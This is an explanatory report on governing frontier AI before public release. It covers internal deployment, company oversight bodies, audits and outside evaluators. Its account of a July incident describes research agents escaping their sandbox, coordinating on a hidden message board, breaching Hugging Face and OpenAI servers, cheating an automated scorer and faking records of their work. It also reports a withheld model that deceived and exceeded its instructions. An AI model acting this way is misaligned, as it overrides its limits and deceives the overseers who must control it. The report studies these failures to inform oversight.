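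This would help small groups like Dogwood, the invented developer with 40 employees, in one respect: they could rent AI researchers instead of hiring people they can't afford. But Alder could also rent them, run thousands of times as many, and give them far more chips for their experiments. The company that makes the best AI researcher can also keep it for internal use or refuse to rent it to a competitor.

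If companies can buy research labor by the chip-hour, a developer with 100 employees could be as powerful as one with 5,000 today. A rule based on research spending would still cover that developer, as long as the law counts the chips running AI researchers as research spending, even if the developer owns them.

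## Does the danger begin before release?

A developer may be in no hurry to sell its best model if that model does much of the company's research. It can use the model internally for months before any check at release. In that time, spies might steal the model, or an employee might misuse a version that lacks the usual safeguards. The model might also do something harmful that nobody asked for, or pass on a hidden fault to the models it helps build.

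This argument was mostly theoretical until this summer, when OpenAI supplied a real case. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California had called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical" in a letter to the governor, according to Mission Local.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software to learn which safeguards they need. For these tests, it switches off some of the protections that customers' versions have and confines each AI agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) to an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

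The trouble began two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents on a shared internal service, and others began to do the same. By May 26, some agents had found a way onto the internet, though OpenAI had tried to block their access. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

OpenAI's technical report describes another missed chance on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' heavy use knocked out the shared service. Security staff took it offline and revoked the agents' access. Rebuilding the service also erased the agents' message board. The leaders in charge of the response didn't realize how important the messages were, and the tests resumed on July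 7.

The agents had a new message board the next day. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

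Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as set. They had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

Between July 10 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. By then some agents had turned to OpenAI's own research computers, where they gained full administrator access to a cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19. The company connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day and made a public announcement on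 July 21.

The agent counts are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that the records they had covered well over 95% of the activity on the board. But OpenAI had limited their review to June 26 through July 13, so the accounts of the early warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own computers come from OpenAI alone.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local says these involved unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the other incidents less severe but asks every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

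Nobody was hurt in July, and the economic damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take control of computers across the entire internet. He doesn't show how he arrived at that timeframe, so it is best read as an informed guess.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, giving the models ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This offers some reassurance about released models, but it also means the models were most dangerous inside the company, where OpenAI had removed those protections on purpose.

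### How long models stay inside

Developers have long had models that the public couldn't use. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Outsiders rarely learn how good such models are before release, but Anthropic's charts from early December include three models that it hasn't released. The table uses figures 机器之心 took from those charts. The outlet dates Fable 5.2 to September, but the table lists it under November because Anthropic released it on November 9, according to Epoch AI. A lower loss and a higher score on Anthropic's capability index are better.

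| Month (2026) | Model | Public? | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | Yes | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| August | Internal model | No | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| September | Internal model | No | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Yes | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| November | Internal model | No | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Since September, Anthropic has had an internal model stronger than Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Its newest internal model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. Anthropic's best public model improved by 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5's release in June to Fable 5.2's in November. At that rate, the public is about three and a half months behind. The lag could be longer or shorter, because some internal models are experiments that never become products.

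These models are also in use. Kaplan confirmed that the one with the lowest loss is the strongest model Anthropic has deployed internally. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August, before releasing it, because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

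### Models that help to build their successors

A model that writes training code, generates data and grades other models can pass its faults on to every later model, so it concerns regulators in a way that a chatbot a few employees use to draft emails hardly does. For example, if it grades too leniently when another model cheats, training will reinforce the cheating, and the next model may be an even worse grader. Reviewers who examine the last model in the series might find the fault but not its source.

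The July incident shows part of this process. The agents that rebuilt the message board ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to this model, agents more often communicated without authorization, tried to find hidden files, and tested the limits of the system. Training rewarded some of this behavior. Before anyone tested the finished model for hacking ability, it had acquired habits that made the test dangerous.

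The investigation depended on a model that had taken part in the attack. Each transcript could run to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of the material. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. Developers face the same problem when they use one model to supervise another.

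Speed makes these problems harder to correct. If each of Anthropic's three unreleased models helped to build the next, the company completed two rounds of AI-assisted development between August and November without releasing any of the three. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning a cycle in which AI builds better AI and people no longer check the work. It is hard to tell how close anyone is to that. METR, which examined Anthropic's research in October, says much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations and the company's own researchers are also uncertain.

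### Rules that reach inside the company

California's SB 53 is the clearest existing law on risks before release. It requires a large developer's safety framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The framework must address these risks before the company uses a model extensively (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*).

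These duties have two weak points. The act doesn't say whether a large test counts as extensive use, and the company decides how thorough its assessments should be.

The duty to report incidents proved too narrow in July. A California official said at a hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it may not have met the threshold in New York or Illinois either, because all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Since nobody was hurt and the damage was small, the break-in could count only if a model had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

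Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when it wasn't clear whether the agents had hidden anything. The later investigation found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The ones the investigators noticed were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. The finding makes deception easier to argue, but a lawyer would still have to show that an attack that did little damage increased the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of surprising or alarming events even when nobody is harmed, along with regular reports on models that aren't public. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has also asked California to strengthen SB 53.

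The EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the European market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before that point, so a model that a developer only tests would seem to be outside the rules.

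It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses in its daily work. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, concludes that internal models are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act but finds four readings that might include them. On one reading, a developer that uses its own AI system in the EU has put it into service there. Ansari goes further, describing the Act as covering internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. The Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if they aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might well be essential to providing it. Until the Commission or a court decides, a developer can reasonably plan on the narrower reading.

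The EU's voluntary Code of Practice applies earlier in one respect, because its security measures, including protection against theft, cover a model's whole lifecycle (Jones Day, *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). However, the report on a model's systemic risks is due only before the model goes on the market, so a model that never goes on the market doesn't need one.

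The proposed speed limits apply inside the company too, but neither of the main ones would have prevented the July attack. Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss would probably have allowed the internal model if it allowed GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two are similar in scale. That limit also doesn't measure reinforcement learning, where much of the bad behavior developed. Amodei's waiting period wouldn't have helped either, because the agents attacked during a test, and waiting is useful only if the developer can contain the model in the meantime.

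Both companies have also slowed down voluntarily, though they can end their pauses whenever they like. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic said in November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

### Who could have acted before July?

Eight weeks passed between the first note on May 12 and the new message board on July 8, so somebody had time to intervene. Each possible point of oversight would have given an overseer a different opportunity to do so.

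A release review would have missed the internal model because OpenAI never planned to release it. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, while officials decided which customers could safely use it. By then the internal model was already out of control inside the company, and on the same day agents in one of OpenAI's tests gained administrator control of the shared internal service.

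A regulator of the whole company would have had the best chance of stopping the attack, though current state laws would not have been enough. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An examiner could have required monitoring of every test involving hacking, particularly since, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months earlier. California's lawsuit, which calls the attack foreseeable, may depend on the same facts.

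State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. The shutdown requirement probably wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI could already stop the tests and its staff decided not to on June 27. An auditor might have noticed the gap in monitoring if the audit had come at the right time.

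**Chips and cloud services.** A compute provider would have seen heavy chip use, which is normal for OpenAI. It could not have told from records of chip-hours whether an agent was solving its task or attacking another company. A supplier could have cut OpenAI off afterwards, but that would have interrupted service to OpenAI's customers.

A named senior manager who had to approve the July 7 restart would have had a strong reason to ask what the agents had been writing to each other. Personal liability might have helped because the necessary information was already in the company but hadn't reached the people in charge. It would have helped much less if the law had punished the on-call staff, who were dealing with something nobody had seen before.

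Rules on customers' uses didn't apply because no customer was involved. Laws against hacking covered the attack, but they work by deterring people, and no person had ordered it. Better security at the target might have limited the damage. Some of the login details the agents used were already exposed on the public internet, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did.

### Why release still matters

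Defenders of release reviews can accept all of this and still argue that release is the most important moment for misuse, because it gives many more people access to a model. If one person in 100,000 would use a powerful model for a serious attack, the expected number of attackers would be about 0.05 among Anthropic's 5,300 employees and 90 among the 9 million business users that OpenAI counted in February. Employees also go through background checks and work under supervision.

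This is a good argument for keeping a check at release, especially for open-weight models. OpenAI also warns that others may deliberately carry out attacks like the one in July as the same abilities spread. But the argument depends on people being the source of the danger. When the model itself misbehaves, the number of users matters less than the number of copies running and what they can reach. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in its July test, with no customers involved.

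A strict check at release could make the earlier stage more dangerous. If approval were slow or uncertain, a developer might keep its best model in-house for longer and still use it for research to gain an advantage over competitors. The public would know less about the most capable models, and outside researchers would have fewer chances to find their faults. A government that tightens release reviews therefore has more reason to ask what developers are doing with models they haven't submitted.

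## Who inside the company can stop a model?

A government can ask about models a developer hasn't submitted, but the answer is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. If a test goes wrong over a weekend, somebody inside the company has to act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have people with the authority to halt a model, at least on paper.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
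|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Executives | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Google and DeepMind executives |
| Who advises | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff | Internal safety councils |
| Who can overrule them | A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company | The board, whose majority a separate trust elects | Alphabet's top executives and board |
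| What the overseers see | Management's briefings on major releases | Management's risk reports | Whatever management passes up |

### A committee, a trust and several councils

OpenAI's arrangement is the most elaborate. OpenAI says that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds the models, and that the Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board. Delaware's attorney general secured this arrangement before letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. According to Delaware News (2025), the committee can require safety measures and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can observe the company's board but isn't a member of it. The California Attorney General (2025) also obtained a condition that the company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders'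 financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

Executives make the decisions, and the committee can overrule them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject.

The committee's powers are unusually strong, but it can use them only if it learns of a problem in time. Much of what it knows comes from management. When the committee took its present form in 2024, The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Those briefings might never cover tests of a model that nobody plans to release.

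The committee's independence is also in doubt. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the foundation's and the company's boards had almost the same members, who largely deferred to Altman. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that fought the original plan, calls the final terms a substantial improvement in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). But it notes that although only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, others can also remove them.

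The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop a model only indirectly. They can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, who can stop the model, but this could easily take longer than a training run. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

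Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves decisions about dangerous abilities to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. Jared Kaplan, who became responsible scaling officer in 2024, is also the company's chief science officer, so one of the two people who can stop a model has a large part in building it.

Google DeepMind has nothing like a foundation or a trust. In February 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework named several councils, run by company insiders, that could review a model with dangerous abilities, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Final authority therefore rests with the parent company, Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes. But Alphabet earns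 most of its money from advertising, so it could probably afford to delay a model more easily than a company that sells little besides AI.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the strongest power a board has and voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They answered to no shareholders, and nobody seriously disputed their legal right to dismiss him.

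The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 reinstated him within days, after nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. A planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, would have made many employees rich. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

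The directors gave staff no examples of what Altman had concealed, which made it hard for anyone to take their side. The board had also known little about the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

The crisis shows that the power to fire the chief executive is a poor substitute for smaller powers. A board that can order a month's delay doesn't have to put everyone's job and shares at risk to get it. The crisis isn't evidence that employees would resist a safety decision about a particular model, because the board never asked them to accept one.

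### The warnings about testing

Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported that the executives told the employees the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no safeguards.

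Neither the committee nor Altman seems to have been central to such decisions. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman wasn't deeply involved, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). The article also includes a spokesman's reply that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously, has channels for reporting them and has slowed some of its development.

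Brockman's influence goes well beyond security. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that in August he called Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her that her time at the company was ending. An executive with that much responsibility for the business has to weigh a warning about tests against a launch date he also cares about.

The emails are good evidence of how executives answered, but they give less support to the claim that a different answer would have prevented the attack, because the published account doesn't identify the tests the employees meant or the monitoring they wanted.

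Getting a warning to the board may not be enough either. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say staff took security concerns to top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The workers argued that foreign governments could obtain the company's secrets fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Most of the directors have been replaced since 2022, but the complaint is much the same as the one in the emails.

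### The model OpenAI withheld

Soon afterwards, OpenAI did stop a model. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond its instructions without checking back. No law required OpenAI to withhold it. GPT-6.2 Astra has since become the company's best public model, so the decision led to a delay rather than the loss of a product.

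Three days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, the second such halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case, the agents had found developer keys for government data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. The company set this condition itself and is the only one that decides when it has been met.

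The August pause had been narrower. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the pause lasted two weeks for the models closest to release, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI's managers can clearly stop a model quickly, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone else there can. The company hasn't said who made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The Safety and Security Committee may have made it, or may have heard about it afterwards. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that his committee could request delays until the company met certain conditions, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever halted a release. In September, CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) noted that he still hadn't commented publicly on the year's incidents. No internal body is publicly known to have stopped a frontier model against the executives'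 wishes.

The committee may become more active. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models on human feedback, joined it in September. In his blog post *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by behavior and results it can verify. That standard is hard for the committee to meet because its proceedings are confidential.

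### The promise Anthropic dropped

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

This is a reasonable argument, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, the time when keeping the promise might hurt the company had come closer. The policy's rules made it easy to revise. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust, so the people who could have enforced the commitment could also remove it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that over two years each of the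 three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard prevented this.

Yet in November, Anthropic chose to delay its next pretraining run, though nothing obliged it to. The promise was a poor guide to when the company would hold back and when it would go ahead. But employees, journalists and regulators can compare a promise's written conditions with what the company does, and they can't do that with a voluntary delay that executives may make or reverse as they like.

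### Three lines and an internal auditor

Large banks use the three lines model to divide responsibility for managing risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) applies it to AI developers. The people who build and run a product manage its risks day to day. Risk and compliance staff set rules for them, advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, who do neither job, check whether the arrangement works and report to the board.

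At OpenAI, for example, the team that ran the hacking tests would have been responsible for containing its agents. A separate risk team would have required monitoring software on every such test. An internal auditor would then have compared the list of tests with the list of monitored systems and found that the software wasn't running on the hacking tests. An auditor can do that check without special insight into AI, and a director can understand the finding.

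In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that internal auditors would find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and offer whistleblowers someone to approach. He concedes that there is little good evidence on how well internal audit works.

Internal oversight has failed at banks. Most large banks had risk staff and internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis. Wells Fargo had an audit department, yet over several years employees under pressure to meet sales targets may have opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. In January 2025, Wells Fargo's regulator fined the bank's former chief auditor $7 million. An auditor can complete every step of an inspection and still avoid telling the board that the company's most profitable practice is the problem.

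Delaware law gives directors some reason to want bad news, because shareholders can sue those who make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's gravest risks to the board. After the 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware judge let such a case against Boeing's directors proceed, partly because no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, both Delaware companies, would probably meet this standard, since a committee that receives regular briefings is usually enough, even if the briefings leave out a great deal.

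### The White House Accord

The day after OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

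1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release, and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

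This is close to Schuett's model with an outside auditor added. It covers training, which a release review doesn't, and the July attack began in the kind of test that the first layer describes. The board committee would also hear directly from the auditors instead of relying on executives' summaries. But the passage on the internal team, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, asks companies only to "empower" it. A team that reports to the head of research could satisfy that wording.

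The accord gives the board committee no explicit power to halt training or a release. It sets no penalties or deadlines, and no public body checks whether the companies comply. Trump called it "morally binding". Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, hasn't signed it.

Other laws might make parts of the accord enforceable. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, so if Alder, the largest of the invented developers, wrote the four layers into its framework and then ignored them, the state could sue. The FTC could also treat a false public claim to have the layers as deceptive. Both routes work only if the company puts a specific commitment in writing, which the accord doesn't require.

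### Can companies police themselves?

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said they were accepting responsibility for safety. In Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg argues that several layers of auditing will help the public trust that the technology works as intended. Customers who distrust a model can buy a competitor's, so a company has a commercial reason to be careful even without a regulator.

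Supporters can also argue that companies know their own systems best and can change a control within days, while Congress might take years to write a rule, and the models it covers might be out of use by then. OpenAI also withheld a finished model without any legal order, which is evidence against the view that companies never put safety ahead of a launch.

Karpf objects that companies abandon good intentions when acting on them becomes expensive. Twelve days before the accord, he wrote that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He believes Amodei is sincere, but not worried enough to delay going public. Amodei had compared outside evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Without that threat,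 he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise supports Karpf, and so does OpenAI's answer to the two employees. The withheld model supports him less, but OpenAI withheld it after a summer of embarrassing disclosures, while politicians in both parties were paying attention. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Self-policing may work best under close scrutiny, and OpenAI's agents were under very little in May.

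Some signers don't think the accord is enough. Amodei called it only "a start", and its text allows for later legislation. A law could keep the four layers and add the missing enforcement. Karpf's argument is much weaker against that combination, because a company that answers to a regulator has its own reasons to want an internal auditor to find problems before the regulator does.

### What would give an internal body leverage

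The Delaware conditions mention halting only releases, although the committee's power to require safety measures might extend to training and tests. A law or company charter could explicitly let the committee halt those too. It could also require the committee's approval before the riskiest steps, such as restarting a test after agents have escaped from it. Requiring approval means somebody has to explain the plan to the committee first, whereas if the committee can only object, a release goes ahead whenever it is busy or uninformed. Approving every experiment would be too slow, so the requirement should cover perhaps a dozen decisions a year.

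**A separate reporting line.** Suppose testers' reports of danger at Alder must pass through four managers to reach the board, and each manager forwards seven in ten of the reports they receive. Only 24% would reach the board. A tester who can write directly to the committee's own staff avoids those losses. OpenAI has moved in the other direction. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the company was putting safety and research under one vice president. A month later, OpenAI was reported to have disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) includes the company's response that the team still exists. The merger could help safety staff learn about problems sooner, since they would work beside the researchers, but the person who settles disputes between the two groups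 is now responsible for both.

**Protected tenure.** An auditor will hesitate to report on a boss who can fire her. European privacy law addresses this problem by barring companies from dismissing or penalizing their data protection officers for doing their jobs, and by requiring that the officers report to the highest level of management. Alder's chief auditor could have the same protection, with the board committee setting her pay and budget. The committee's members also need some security, since they will know that most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within days. Fixed terms of several years, with removal only for misconduct, would help.

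A manager who overrules a safety objection should have to send the committee written reasons within a few days. The committee should also have to record its reasons when it allows a model that its own staff opposed. OpenAI's two employees had already put their concerns in writing. Under this rule, Kolter's committee would have received the executives' answer about the release schedule, and the name of whoever made the decision, months before the break-in.

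## Can outsiders see enough to enforce anything?

Even if the committee received written reasons, those reasons would stay inside the company. A regulator who wants to enforce a compute threshold, a safety framework or a manager's duty needs to know how much computing a training run used, which tests the staff skipped and who allowed it. The developer holds almost all of this information. Outsiders can rely on what the company publishes, test its finished models, audit the firm, place people in its offices, or inspect its records of chip use. Some of these methods require much more trust in the company than others.

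### What Anthropic reports about itself

The easiest source for outsiders to get is the developer's own account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which is more than 80 pages long, argues from eight linked claims that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behavior or aims that their developer didn't intend. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that a severe hidden fault affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such a fault did exist, so its case depends heavily on the fault not existing.

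An outsider who sees only the public version of a report may get a firmer answer than the company gives itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the passage on research speed in Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had access to the private figures, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

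METR (2026) had already found a larger problem in May, when it concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

### What METR could and couldn't confirm in October

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After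 seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion that rests on limited abilities gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic has built several stronger ones since July. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from the private version of the report. They could test its reasoning, but if Anthropic had left out an unmonitored system, they would probably not have known. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

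In November, METR reviewed the same report's section on automated research, this time with much more access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### From testing the model to examining the firm

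Outside testing of unreleased models is well established. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. On June 26, METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. But no test of the finished model could have shown that agents were already out of control inside OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for letting outsiders in much earlier, partly because risk depends on more than the model. It also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm.

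METR took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they monitored the models' use. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four, but it could publish a company's non-public information only with that company's approval. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically, independent of model releases.

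Even short visits can turn up faults. At Anthropic's invitation, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems early this year. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, also by invitation, with one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. The testers in both exercises found vulnerabilities that were new to them.

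### Six evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access to a developer's staff, systems and documents is close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced such access for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access to internal tools as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team.

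METR publishes its own conclusions. Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions of sensitive information. SecureBio and Accenture also work with Anthropic, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of the company's research speed, which shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusions rest on material they can't see, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

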